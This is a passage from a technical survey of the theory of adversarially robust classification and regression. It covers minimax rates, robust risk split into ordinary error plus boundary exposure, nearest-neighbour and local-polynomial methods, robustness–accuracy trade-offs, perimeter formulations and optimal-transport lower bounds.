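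The other rows hold the set of distributions fixed and change the task. On these data an ordinary learner needs far fewer examples than in its worst case, so an attack can raise the number needed. In the second row, the number rises to d/τ. In the Gaussian model, it stays far below that level. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25, ε²√d is about 3.5, whereas d/τ at τ = 0.01 is about 307,000.

The worst-case theorem therefore does not imply that a robust image classifier can be trained on as few images as an ordinary one. If photographs are easy data for ordinary learning, robust learning may still require more of them, as the SVHN experiment suggests.

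### The guarantees by assumption

The table below lists the main upper bounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Only the two bounds labelled as Gaussian require Gaussian data. The last row comes from the theory of smooth label probabilities, which the next section explains.

| Assumption on the data | Learner and source | Loss | Benchmark | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | RERM over half-spaces, Cullina and colleagues | 0-1 | Best half-space under attack | √(d/n) |
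| Inputs on a line | RERM with at most k label changes, extending Dobriban and colleagues | 0-1 | Best in class under attack | √(k/n) |
| None | Vote over RERMs, Hanneke and Shaeiri | 0-1 | Best in class under attack | √(R*V/n) + V/n |
| None, but bounded weights | Linear scores, Awasthi and colleagues | Ramp | Worst-case training loss | Rad(F) + εD/√n, for fixed ρ |
| Bounded inputs | Shallow network with a tuned threshold, Li and Telgarsky | Logistic | Best of all under attack | n^(−1/20), if the reference network stays fixed |
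| Margin exponent α after the attack | Any learner with excess surrogate risk 1/√n, from Frank's argument | Hinge | Best of all under attack | n^(−α/(2+2α)) |
| Label probability away from one half, smooth target | Deep networks, Liu and colleagues | Hinge | Best of all under attack | n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + ε |
| Separable with room to spare | Adversarial perceptron, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 0-1 | Zero robust risk | ρ_ε²/n |
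| Small-ball condition | Smoothed RERM, Dohmatob | Smoothed 0-1 | Best linear classifier under attack | √(d/n) |
| Two Gaussian classes | Plug-in classifier, Dan and colleagues | 0-1 | Best of all under attack | e^(−S²/8)·d/n |
| Log-concave inputs with light tails | Corrected polynomial, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* | 0-1 | Best half-space, no attack | τ + ε, with d^(1/τ²) examples |
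| Gaussian inputs, any labels | Polynomial with an extra variable, Lange and colleagues | 0-1 | Best of boundary profile K, no attack | τ + Kε, in time d^(K²/τ² + K⁴ε²/τ⁴) |
| Smooth label probability, margin condition, density bounded above and below | Local polynomials, Zhang and colleagues | 0-1 | Ordinary Bayes risk | n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) plus a term in ε |

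## Smoothness, label noise and attack radius: rates without a parametric model

Most of the guarantees so far restrict either the classifier to a class such as half-spaces or the distribution to Gaussians and similar distributions. Zhang and colleagues found the minimax rate without either restriction. They assume only that the label probability η changes smoothly, that few inputs have η near one half, and that the inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube. One term of the rate shrinks as n grows, and the other depends on the attack radius ε. The proof starts by splitting the robust risk into inaccuracy and exposure to attack.

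### Inaccuracy plus exposure

An input is exposed if the classifier f gives both labels within ε of it. The boundary susceptibility B(f) is the probability that X is exposed. Let E(f) be the ordinary excess risk of f, and let R_B be the ordinary Bayes risk. For every classifier and every distribution,

½ ( E(f) + B(f) ) ≤ R(f) − R_B ≤ E(f) + B(f).

The proof takes one input x at a time. Let m(x) = |η(x) − 1/2|. The Bayes classifier is wrong at x with probability 1/2 − m(x), and the opposite label is wrong with probability 1/2 + m(x), so choosing it increases the probability of error at x by 2m(x).

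If x is not exposed, the attack has no effect there. The input adds the same amount, either 0 or 2m(x), to the excess robust risk and to E(f), and it adds nothing to B(f).

If x is exposed, the attacker can cause an error whatever the true label is, so the robust loss is 1 and the excess is 1 − (1/2 − m(x)) = 1/2 + m(x). x adds 1 to B(f) and either 0 or 2m(x) to E(f), for a total of either 1 or 1 + 2m(x). The excess is half the larger total and at most the smaller one. Averaging over all inputs gives both inequalities.

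For the five points with a threshold at 2.5 and ε = 1, E(f) is 0.2, B(f) is 0.4, and the excess robust risk is their sum, 0.6. The factor of two matters when labels are noisy, because an exposed input with η = 1/2 adds 1 to B(f) but only 1/2 to the excess.

The argument requires only that the ball contain x, so the decomposition holds for any attack set that contains x. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes of prediction within the ball, is based on an exact decomposition from 2019. The second term of that decomposition counts only the exposed inputs that f labels correctly. B(f) is easier to bound by geometry because it depends only on the decision regions and the distribution of the inputs, not on the labels.

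### Nearest neighbours: accurate but exposed

A classifier can have a low ordinary error and still be vulnerable to small perturbations at almost every input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved this in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label of the k closest training examples. Suppose η is continuous near x and lies strictly between 0 and 1. If k stays fixed as n grows, the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently converges to 0.

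With k = 1, this happens because every small ball around x eventually contains a training example with the rarer label. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the ordinary error converges to 0.18, but the susceptibility and the robust risk both converge to 1 for every ε > 0.

Larger neighbourhoods average out the noise. Wang and colleagues showed that with k of order √(dn ln n), the k-nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, this is about 430 neighbours, ignoring constants, whereas the ordinary rate for β = 1 gives about 100. They considered such a large k impractical and did not know whether it was necessary. They instead proposed running the one-nearest-neighbour rule on a cleaned training set. The cleaning step keeps the examples whose labels clearly agree with those around them, then removes as few of the others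 as it can to leave opposite labels far apart.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) proposed a simpler rule, adversarial pruning, which removes examples until those with opposite labels are well separated but does not protect the confident ones. In the five-point example at ε = 1, only the points at 2 and 3 conflict. If pruning removes the point at 2, the one-nearest-neighbour rule gives label 1 up to 7.5 and label 0 beyond. Its robust risk is 0.2, the lowest any classifier can reach.

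Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that a nearest-neighbour or kernel classifier trained on pruned data converges to the most robust and accurate classifier as n grows. On well-separated data, these classifiers converge without pruning, but some other non-parametric methods do not. A classifier trained on Wang and colleagues' cleaned training set has a different limit, because the confident examples in that set make it follow the Bayes classifier.

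These results from 2017 to 2020 established consistency but not a rate for the excess robust risk. The theorem for large k holds at finite n, but only for inputs well away from the decision boundary, and most successful attacks occur near it.

### The minimax rate

Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions about the data:

1. Along each coordinate j, η has its own smoothness βⱼ.
2. The margin condition holds with exponent α.
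3. The inputs fill the unit cube, with a density between two positive constants.

The exponents cannot take arbitrary values. If η is Lipschitz and crosses one half inside the cube, a share of the inputs at least proportional to t has η within t of one half, so α is at most 1. For equal smoothness β below 1, the same reasoning gives α ≤ 1/β. If α were larger, η could not cross one half, and a constant classifier would reach the ordinary Bayes risk under every attack. The theorem therefore requires α times the smaller of 1 and the largest βⱼ to be at most 1. The lower bound also needs α·β̄ ≤ d, where

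β̄ = d / (1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d)

is the harmonic mean of the smoothness values. Under a Euclidean attack of radius ε, the smallest worst-case excess over the ordinary Bayes risk is then of order

n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + A(ε).

The attack term A(ε) depends on α and on β_min, the smoothness in the roughest direction.

| Case | Attack term A(ε) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α·β_min < 1 | ε^(β_min(1+α)/(β_min+1)) | α = 1/2, β_min = 1: ε^(3/4) |
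| α·β_min = 1, β_min > 1 | ε(1 + ln(1/ε)) | α = 1/2, β_min = 2 |
| α·β_min = 1, β_min ≤ 1 | ε | α = 1, β_min = 1 |
| α·β_min > 1 | ε | α = 1, β_min = 2, d ≥ 2 |

Audibert and Tsybakov found the statistical term in 2007 for ordinary classification with equal smoothness in every direction. A learner can estimate η to within an error s of order n^(−β̄/(2β̄+d)). This error can change the predicted label only at inputs where η is within about s of one half. Such inputs have probability at most of order s^α, and a wrong label at one of them raises the probability of error there by at most about 2s. The excess risk is therefore at most of order s^(1+α).

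Making one coordinate smoother while the other stays rough improves the statistical term but not the attack term. With d = 2, α = 1 and smoothness 1/2 in both coordinates, the statistical term is n^(−1/3). Raising the second coordinate's smoothness to 2 improves this term to n^(−4/9), but the attack term stays at ε^(2/3) because the attacker can still move in the rough direction.

The attack term is the worst-case order of the gap between the ordinary Bayes risk and the lowest robust risk, so more data cannot reduce it. When ε is small enough, the statistical term is larger. With equal smoothness and αβ < 1, the two terms have the same order when ε is of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), which is 0.01 for β = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000.

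If ε stays fixed as n grows, the rate becomes a constant, so the theorem does not show how quickly a learner approaches the best robust classifier. The theorem is also of little use for raw images, which do not fill the cube as the third assumption requires. With d = 3,072 and α = β = 1, halving the statistical term would also take 2^1537 times as much data.

### Erasing or keeping a small region

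If η has equal smoothness β ≤ 1, the susceptibility of the Bayes classifier is at most of order ε^(αβ). This follows from the margin condition, because if the Bayes label changes within ε of x, then η crosses one half there, and η(x) is within a constant times ε^β of one half. For α = 1/2 and β = 1, the bound is of order √ε, but the table gives the smaller value ε^(3/4). Some other classifier must therefore do better under attack by giving up ordinary accuracy.

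For example, on an interval of the line, η might be above one half by about h^β on one stretch of length h and below it by the same amount on another. A classifier can either predict the same label on both stretches or a different label on each.

If a classifier gives the whole interval one label, it is wrong on one of the stretches, which adds about h·h^β = h^(β+1) to the ordinary excess risk. If it keeps a boundary inside the interval, an attack can push inputs within ε of the boundary across it, which adds order ε to the susceptibility. The combined increase is therefore at least a constant times the smaller of h^(β+1) and ε for every classifier, however much data it has. The two terms are equal when h = ε^(1/(β+1)).

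The margin condition limits the number of such intervals. Their total length can be at most of order h^(αβ), which leaves room for h^(αβ−1) of them. Each costs ε, so the total is

ε·h^(αβ−1) = ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

With α = 1/2, β = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the balance is at h = 0.01, with ten intervals and a total loss of 0.001. The Bayes classifier keeps regions of any size, so if η instead has 100 intervals of length 0.0001, the classifier's susceptibility is about 0.01.

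The logarithmic case arises when the worst η can have one such interval at every scale. Zhang and colleagues construct an η that oscillates ever faster and with ever smaller amplitude as x approaches 0. Each halving of the distance to 0 contains one region where η is above one half and one where it is below. Each of these pairs contributes ε until the scale falls below ε^(1/(β+1)), and the number of scales before that point is proportional to ln(1/ε).

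In the linear cases, a single decision boundary is enough to raise the risk under attack by order ε. For example, if X is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, an attack of radius ε can push a fraction 2ε of the inputs across the threshold at 1/2.

### Fitting polynomials in wider cells

The classifier that attains the rate is an old one with a new bandwidth. It cuts the cube into rectangular cells with side hⱼ in direction j and fits a polynomial of fixed degree to the 0 and 1 labels in each cell by least squares. An input gets label 1 if the polynomial in its cell is at least 1/2. (A cell with too little information gets the constant polynomial 1/2.) The sides are of order

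hⱼ = max( n^(−β̄/(βⱼ(2β̄+d))), ε^(β_min/(βⱼ(β_min+1))) ).

With equal smoothness, the cell width becomes the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and ε^(1/(β+1)). The first is the usual choice without an attack. The second is the width at which erasing a detail adds as much error as keeping it, so the cells blur details that would add more error if kept.

For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, counting cells shows why the susceptibility stays small. The estimation error is of order h^β, so the fitted boundary can pass only through cells where η comes that close to one half. By the margin condition, these cells have total volume at most of order h^(αβ), so there are at most about h^(αβ−d) of them. Because the polynomial in each cell has fixed degree, its boundary there has area at most of order h^(d−1), and the inputs within ε of it fill a volume of order ε·h^(d−1). Multiplying by the number of cells gives a susceptibility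 of order ε·h^(αβ−1). Wider cells reduce this quantity but raise the approximation part of the ordinary excess risk, which is of order h^(β(1+α)).

### Choosing the bandwidth by robust risk on held-out data

These bandwidths depend on smoothness values that a learner doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues therefore set aside about n/ln n examples and fit one classifier for each combination of side lengths from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, none shorter than ε. They keep the classifier with the lowest empirical robust risk on the held-out examples. This step is RERM over a finite list, which has about a hundred members for d = 2 and n = 10,000.

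With N candidates and n₂ held-out examples, the expected excess over the ordinary Bayes risk is at most twice that of the best candidate plus a term of order

( ln(2N) / n₂ )^((1+α)/(2+α)).

For α = 1, the exponent is 2/3, compared with 1/2 from Hoeffding's inequality. It is larger because, under the margin condition, a classifier with small excess robust risk rarely differs in loss from the Bayes classifier. The difference between their losses therefore has a small variance, and its held-out average is more accurate.

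If α·β̄ < d, the selection term is smaller than the statistical term, and the learner attains the minimax rate without knowing the smoothness or α. It must still know ε and compute each candidate's robust loss exactly.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

A wider bandwidth lowers the susceptibility but raises the ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues determined the exact trade-off in rates for β_min ≤ 1 and α·β_min < 1. Suppose the expected ordinary excess risk must be at most b for every distribution in the class. No learner can achieve this if b is below the order of the ordinary minimax rate. For larger b, the best excess robust risk is the usual statistical term plus an attack term that depends on b. In the table, β stands for β_min.

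| Allowed ordinary excess b | Attack term | For α = 1/2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε^(β(1+α)) | ε^(αβ) | ε^(1/2) |
| Between the two limits | ε·b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) | ε·b^(−1/3) |
| Above ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | ε^(3/4) |

If the learner may lose only very little ordinary accuracy, it must keep almost every detail of the Bayes classifier, and its susceptibility is of the same order as that classifier's. Beyond the upper limit, giving up more ordinary accuracy does not improve the rate.

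For example, let d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2). The best ordinary rate is n^(−1/2). The attack radius ε is well above the transition radius of n^(−2/3), so the attack term dominates the robust rate.

| | Cells chosen for ordinary accuracy | Cells chosen for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Cell width | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) |
| Ordinary excess risk | n^(−1/2) | n^(−3/8) |
| Boundary susceptibility | n^(−1/3) | n^(−3/8) |
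| Excess robust risk | n^(−1/3) | n^(−3/8) |

The lower bound shows that any learner that keeps the ordinary rate n^(−1/2) over the whole class has a worst-case excess robust risk of at least order n^(−1/3), so the first column does not reflect a weakness of local polynomials. The same conflict occurs whenever ε shrinks to 0 but stays well above the transition radius.

In this example the conflict is mild. The two robust rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.5 for 10,000 examples and reaches 2 only at about 17 million. Unknown constants could easily hide this difference at ordinary sample sizes.

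### Attacks that ignore the fitted classifier

Weaker attackers do much less damage. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied two perturbations that do not depend on the fitted classifier. One moves the input a distance ε in a random direction. The other moves it to the point in the ball where the true η favours the opposite label most. For smoothness β up to 1, the minimax excess over the ordinary Bayes risk is the larger of

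n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) and ε^(β(1+α)).

For α = 1/2, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the attack term is 0.001, whereas the worst-case term is about 0.03. The prescribed attack cannot exploit stray regions in the fitted classifier, and it depends on x but not on the label Y. It can push an input across a nearby boundary, but the two labels were almost equally likely for that input, so the switch raises the probability of error by only 2m(x). A worst-case attacker sees Y and can cause an error for either label, which raises the probability of error by at least 1/2.

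Ordinary k-nearest neighbours with a suitable k attains the rate of Xing and colleagues, so these attacks do not require a special classifier. In the smoother case they analyse in detail, both perturbations add a term of order ε². In their formulas, this term is 2d times larger for the prescribed attack than for random noise, because most of a random step runs parallel to the boundary. They also found that adding the same random noise to the training inputs gives no improvement when ε is small.

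Xing and colleagues suggest that their general formula also covers smoothness 2 with α = 1. This is correct for the term in n, but the formula would give an attack term of ε⁴, which contradicts their own direct calculation of ε², so it should be used only up to β = 1.

### Regression needs less smoothing

Predicting a number is less fragile than predicting a label, because a small change in the prediction causes only a small error. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) studies the largest error over all inputs and allowed perturbations. Let f now be the unknown regression function, and suppose the learner receives the perturbed input x′. The true input can be any point within ε of x′, so the correct answer can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values of f within that distance. The best single answer is the midpoint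 of these two values, and its worst-case error is half the difference between them.

A learner can imitate this rule by estimating f as usual and then reporting the midpoint of the estimate's range over each ball. Its expected error is at most the ordinary worst-point error of the estimate plus half the largest range of f over any ball. When the estimate is optimal, no estimator can have a smaller error than either part, so the sum is within a factor of two of the best possible. If f has a jump of size 1, the second part is at least 1/2 for every positive ε.

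The shape of the attack can matter here. If f has smoothness βⱼ ≤ 1 in direction j and the attacker can move coordinate j by εⱼ, the attack term is the largest εⱼ^βⱼ, so an attack confined to a smoother coordinate does less harm. The classification theorem covers only Euclidean balls, and Zhang and colleagues leave other attack sets open.

A year later, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended the theory to average errors. With equal smoothness β in every direction, the minimax rate for the average of the worst error raised to a power q ≥ 1 is

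ε^(q·min(1,β)) + n^(−qβ/(2β+d)).

A local polynomial estimator attains this rate with cells of width max(ε, n^(−1/(2β+d))). When the attack radius determines the width, regression needs cells of order ε and classification needs cells of order ε^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.01 and 0.1. Classification needs wider cells because a small ripple in the fitted function can cross one half, which creates a new decision boundary and makes every input within ε of it vulnerable to attack. In regression, a small ripple adds only a small error. Peng and Yang also gave an estimator that adapts to unknown β and ε, with a rate that is slower by at most a logarithmic factor.

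Without an attack, a regression model can interpolate, or fit its training data exactly, without worsening the rate for squared error. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that under attack, interpolation adds a term of order nε^d to the rate while nε^d is small. The fraction of inputs within ε of a training example is about nε^d. The attacker can move such an input onto the example, where an interpolating model reproduces the noise in the training label.

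Once the attack radius ε reaches order n^(−1/d), the risk of every interpolating estimator stops converging to 0. When d = 2, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million, so more data can make an interpolating model less robust at a fixed radius. This effect disappears if the model's predictions may differ from the training labels by a large enough multiple of √(ln n) times the noise level, but such a model barely interpolates.

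In a one-dimensional simulation with 80 examples, raising the attack radius from 0 to 0.05 increased the median loss of an ordinary local polynomial from 0.072 to 0.158. The median loss of an interpolating version that is optimal without an attack rose from 0.093 to 0.827. Peng and Yang apply their lower bound to neural networks whose total squared training error is at most a constant times the noise variance. The theorem does not cover networks whose training is stopped before they fit the noise.

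### Simulations and a breast-cancer dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier, ALPHA, with 100 repetitions at each of 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. ALPHA averages local linear and quadratic fits, chooses bandwidths by held-out robust risk, and takes a majority vote over 11 random splits of the sample.

The first simulation used 400 examples, uniform inputs on a line and

η(x) = 1/2 + (2x − 1)|2x − 1| / 4.

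Choosing the bandwidth by robust risk instead of ordinary risk lowered the excess robust risk, and the advantage grew with ε. The ordinary excess risk rose only slightly. By direct calculation, the threshold at 1/2 has an excess robust risk of about ε, while a constant classifier has 1/12 (about 0.083) at every radius. The constant classifier, which has no decision boundary, therefore becomes the better of the two just beyond the largest radius tested.

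In a two-dimensional simulation with η rough in one coordinate and linear in the other, using a separate bandwidth for each coordinate gave a lower robust risk than a common bandwidth at small radii, but the difference faded as ε grew. Another simulation, with 3,000 examples, minimised the true excess robust risk subject to a limit on the ordinary excess risk. As the limit rose, the minimum stayed level, then fell, then levelled off again, as the theory predicts. This minimisation used the true distribution, which no learner knows.

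The last simulation compared ALPHA with adversarial pruning followed by k-nearest neighbours, the robust one-nearest-neighbour rule of Wang and colleagues, and neural networks trained with projected gradient descent or TRADES. ALPHA had the lowest robust risk at small and moderate radii for 200, 400 and 600 examples, and remained competitive at larger radii. The data suited ALPHA because η was again rough in one direction and linear in the other.

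Zhang and colleagues then used the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which contain 357 benign and 212 malignant cases. They predicted the diagnosis from three measurements of cell nuclei, converted each to a rank between 0 and 1, and applied the attacks to the ranks. Each of 100 random splits used 80% of the cases for training. They trained all five methods against attacks of radius 0.08. The table gives the test error averaged over the 17 radii.

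| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| Network, projected gradient descent | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| Network, TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Pruning and k-nearest neighbours | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust one-nearest neighbour | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

ALPHA performed about as well as the networks at small radii and better at larger ones, while both nearest-neighbour methods did worse at every radius. The average gap between ALPHA and the better network is 0.0044, or about half a case in a test set of 114. The gap to the nearest-neighbour methods is about three to four cases.

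## How close the learned decision region comes to the ideal one

The guarantees so far bound a risk, and a classifier can have a low risk even if part of its decision region is badly wrong. Suppose the inputs fill a ten-dimensional unit cube evenly, and a nearly perfect classifier also gives label 1 inside a ball of radius 0.1, far from any input where label 1 is more likely. The ball contains about one input in four billion. Even under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.1, the ball affects only about one input in four million. To rule out such balls, a theorem has to bound the distance between the learned decision region and the ideal one. The theorems that do so start from a formula for the robust risk that contains the perimeter of the region.

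### Robust risk as ordinary risk plus a perimeter

Let A be the set of inputs that a classifier labels 1. An attacker can cause an error on an example with label 0 if it lies in A or less than ε away from it. The examples inside A are errors even without an attack, so the attack adds only those in a strip of width ε just outside A. In the same way, it adds the examples with label 1 in a strip just inside A. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, therefore write

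R(A) = ordinary risk of A + ε · Per(A),

where

Per(A) = (1/ε) · [ P(Y = 0, X in the outer strip) + P(Y = 1, X in the inner strip) ].

For small ε, the probability of a strip along a smooth boundary is close to ε times the boundary's length (or surface area, in more than two dimensions), weighted by the density of the data. Per(A) therefore behaves like a perimeter, except that parts of the boundary where there is no data add nothing to it.

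The formula is exact for every distribution, including the empirical distribution of a sample, and for any way of measuring distance. It splits the risk the same way as the decomposition behind TRADES, but the link to perimeters lets researchers use tools from geometry.

One such tool turns the search for the best region into a convex problem by replacing the region with a function u that takes values between 0 and 1. The loss on an example with label 0 is the highest value of u within ε of it, and the loss on an example with label 1 is one minus the lowest value of u within ε of it. The average loss is convex in u, and Bungert and colleagues prove that its minimum equals the lowest robust risk of any region. The sets where a minimising u exceeds a given level are then optimal regions. This works only if the region may have any shape, so it does not make exact RERM over half-spaces easier.

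### Corners and thin parts

The perimeter term favours regions with short boundaries. For example, let the Bayes region be the quadrant of the plane where both coordinates are positive. Suppose the inputs have density 1 near the corner, and η is 1/2 on the boundary and rises by 1/2 per unit of distance into the region.

Cutting off the corner along a diagonal that removes a length s from each side raises the ordinary risk by s³/12, because the labels in the removed triangle are wrong more often. But it also shortens the boundary by (2 − √2)s, so a Euclidean attack adds about 0.59εs less to the risk. The table gives both effects for ε = 0.01.

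| Length s cut from each side | Added ordinary risk | Saving under attack | Change in robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.00029 | −0.00028 |
| 0.10 | 0.00008 | 0.00059 | −0.00050 |
| 0.15 | 0.00028 | 0.00088 | −0.00060 |
| 0.20 | 0.00067 | 0.00117 | −0.00050 |
| 0.30 | 0.00225 | 0.00176 | +0.00049 |

The best cut has s ≈ 1.5√ε, or about 0.15 here. This leaves the original corner 0.11 away from the new region, about eleven times the attack radius. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the same two effects for a rounded tip and also find a distance of order √ε.

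Smooth boundaries move much less. If the Bayes region is a disc of radius 1 and η changes at the same rate, shrinking the disc's radius by r raises ordinary risk by about πr² and reduces the added risk from attack by 2πεr, so the best r is ε. A straight edge does not move, because shifting it does not change its length.

A thin part of the region can vanish. Erasing a long band of width h adds h²/4 per unit of length to the robust risk and removes 2ε, so the risk falls overall if h is below about 2.8√ε. At ε = 0.01, minimising the robust risk removes bands up to about 0.28 wide.

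Whether a corner is worth cutting also depends on the attack norm. An ℓ∞ attacker can push a point across a diagonal edge from up to √2·ε away, so the strip along a diagonal of length √2·s has area 2εs. The strips along the two sides it replaces have the same total area, so cutting the corner does not reduce the area exposed to attack.

### Convergence as the attack weakens

As ε shrinks, the perimeter term loses influence and the best robust region should approach the Bayes region. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, proved that it converges in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either region to the other. If the robust region includes even a tiny ball far from the Bayes region, this distance is large. The theorem holds on any bounded part of the space if both class densities are continuous and bounded and their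 difference crosses zero at a non-zero rate along the Bayes region's boundary.

Under these conditions, the distance is at most of order ε^(1/(d+2)). To prove this, suppose the best robust region contains a point at distance r from the Bayes region. In a ball around that point with radius proportional to r, label 0 is more likely than label 1 by a margin proportional to r. Removing the ball from an optimal region can't lower the risk, which limits the volume of the region inside the ball. Morris and Murray repeat this argument on d successively smaller balls, and each repetition tightens the limit by a factor of order ε/r². The final limit is of order ε^(d+1)/r^(d+2). But the ε-expansion of even a single point has volume of order ε^d, so r^(d+2) can be at most of order ε.

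They attributed the exponent to crude volume bounds and expected the true rate to be ε. In 2026, Morris and colleagues confirmed this for smooth boundaries and found a slower rate when the boundary has corners.

| Boundary of the Bayes region | Bound on the distance | At ε = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 2024 theorem | ε^(1/(d+2)) | 0.32 for d = 2, 0.68 for d = 10 |
| Rough, 2026 theorem | √ε | 0.1 |
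| Regular, 2026 theorem | ε | 0.01 |

A rough boundary is locally the graph of a Lipschitz function, so it may have corners but no cusps. For a Euclidean attack, a boundary is regular if its direction changes at a bounded rate. For ℓ∞ attacks, regular regions include cubes with sides parallel to the axes, which fits the calculation above. The 2026 theorem also requires the more likely label's lead in probability to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

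The new proof removes a single ball of radius b, together with everything within ε of it. This protects the examples with label 0 inside the ball, but it exposes examples with label 1 up to 2ε outside it. The ball of radius b + 2ε has (1 + 2ε/b)^d times the volume of the original ball, or about 1 + 2dε/b times for small ε. The removal therefore lowers the robust risk once the lead of label 0 over label 1 exceeds a constant times dε/b.

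If the boundary is rough, the ball must fit between the stray point and the Bayes region, so b is proportional to r. The lead is also proportional to r, and removal helps once r exceeds a constant times √(dε). If the boundary is regular, a ball of fixed radius fits, and the threshold drops to a constant times dε. The dimension has moved from the exponent to the constant, but it still matters for raw images. With d = 3,072, dε is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.0003.

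Morris and colleagues call both rates optimal, but they have not proved a lower bound. They support the claim with calculations like the one for the corner, which use a simplified risk and a single family of shapes.

Cusps show why the theorem needs a condition on the boundary. For the spike where |y| < x² and x > 0, with the same η as before, the best robust region leaves out the part narrower than about 2.8√ε, so the tip of the spike is roughly 1.2·ε^(1/4) from the region. At ε = 0.01, this distance is 0.38, compared with 0.11 for the corner.

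These distances measure how far the boundary moves, not how often the classifier errs. If a regular boundary moves by order ε, the labels change only in a strip of that width, where the probabilities of the two labels differ by at most order ε, so the ordinary risk rises by only order ε². Most of the excess robust risk comes from the attack on inputs near the boundary, which adds order ε wherever the boundary lies.

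### The same result from a finite sample

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a sample of n examples. The learner labels only the sample points, and the attacker can move an example only to another sample point less than ε away. An example with label 0 counts as an error if the learner gives label 1 to any sample point less than ε away, and vice versa. The learner chooses the labelling with the fewest errors.

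This problem differs greatly from the real one when the data are sparse. If no two sample points are within ε of each other, the attacker cannot move any of them, and the learner reproduces every training label, including the noisy ones. The sample must therefore be dense along the boundary at scale ε. The learner does not know where the boundary is, so every ball of radius ε in the domain should contain data. About ε^(−d) such balls fit in a bounded domain, so ln(1/ε)/ε^d examples may be enough.

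The theorem also needs a bound on how much a region's probability changes when the sample replaces the true distribution. Let s be the smallest distance for which we can move each class's probability onto its sample points without moving any of it further than s. For d > 2, s is of order (ln n / n)^(1/d). The change comes mainly from inputs within s of the region's boundary. For the ε-expansion of a finite set of points, this layer makes up at most a fraction of order ds/ε of the volume. ChatGPT supplied the first proof of this bound, which extends the theorem to norms with corners such as ℓ∞.

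The error s/ε must be smaller than the correct label's lead at the distance the theorem guarantees. For rough boundaries, that lead is of order √ε, so s must be below order ε^(3/2). For regular boundaries, it is of order ε, so s must be slightly below order ε². The learned region then satisfies the same bounds, of order √ε for rough boundaries and ε for regular ones, with a failure probability that falls faster than 1/n.

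These conditions require about ε^(−3d/2) and slightly more than ε^(−2d) examples, respectively. Morris and colleagues summarise both with an upper bound of about ε^(−3d). The table gives the counts for ε = 0.1, without constants or logarithms.

| Number of examples | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One per ε-ball, ε^(−d) | 100 | 10^10 |
| Rough boundary, ε^(−3d/2) | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Regular boundary, ε^(−2d) | 10,000 | 10^20 |
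| Summary bound, ε^(−3d) | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |

The count of 10^30 is an upper bound for one learner that ignores the shape of the region, and no lower bound accompanies it, so it does not show that robust learning in ten dimensions is infeasible. The exponent could not drop below d for a regular boundary, but only because this learner outputs a set of sample points, and a finite set needs at least order ε^(−d) points to come within order ε of every point of a solid region. A learner that outputs a half-space does not face this limit.

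The theorem compares the learned region with the Bayes region, so at a fixed ε more data does not reduce the guaranteed distance. The theorem gives no rate at which the learned region approaches the best robust region. It also requires both labels to occur with at least a fixed density everywhere in the domain, which excludes separated classes and noiseless labels.

### The best possible robust risk as a matching problem

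Even without finding the best region, we can calculate its robust risk. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, do this for two equally common classes. Pair all the probability in one class with that in the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can move both inputs to the same point, which for a norm ball means that they are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise. If T is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest robust risk of any classifier is

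R* = (1 − T)/2.

No classifier can be robustly correct on both members of a pair with transport cost 0, so R* cannot be lower. A duality theorem shows that it cannot be higher either. For a finite sample, this amounts to König's theorem, which says that the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no example equals the smallest number of examples we must discard to remove every conflict. In the five-point example at ε = 1, the only conflicting pair is 2 and 3, so we discard one point in five and R* = 0.2. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) also expresses R* through a transport cost, and finds the best pairings for one-dimensional normal, uniform and triangular distributions.

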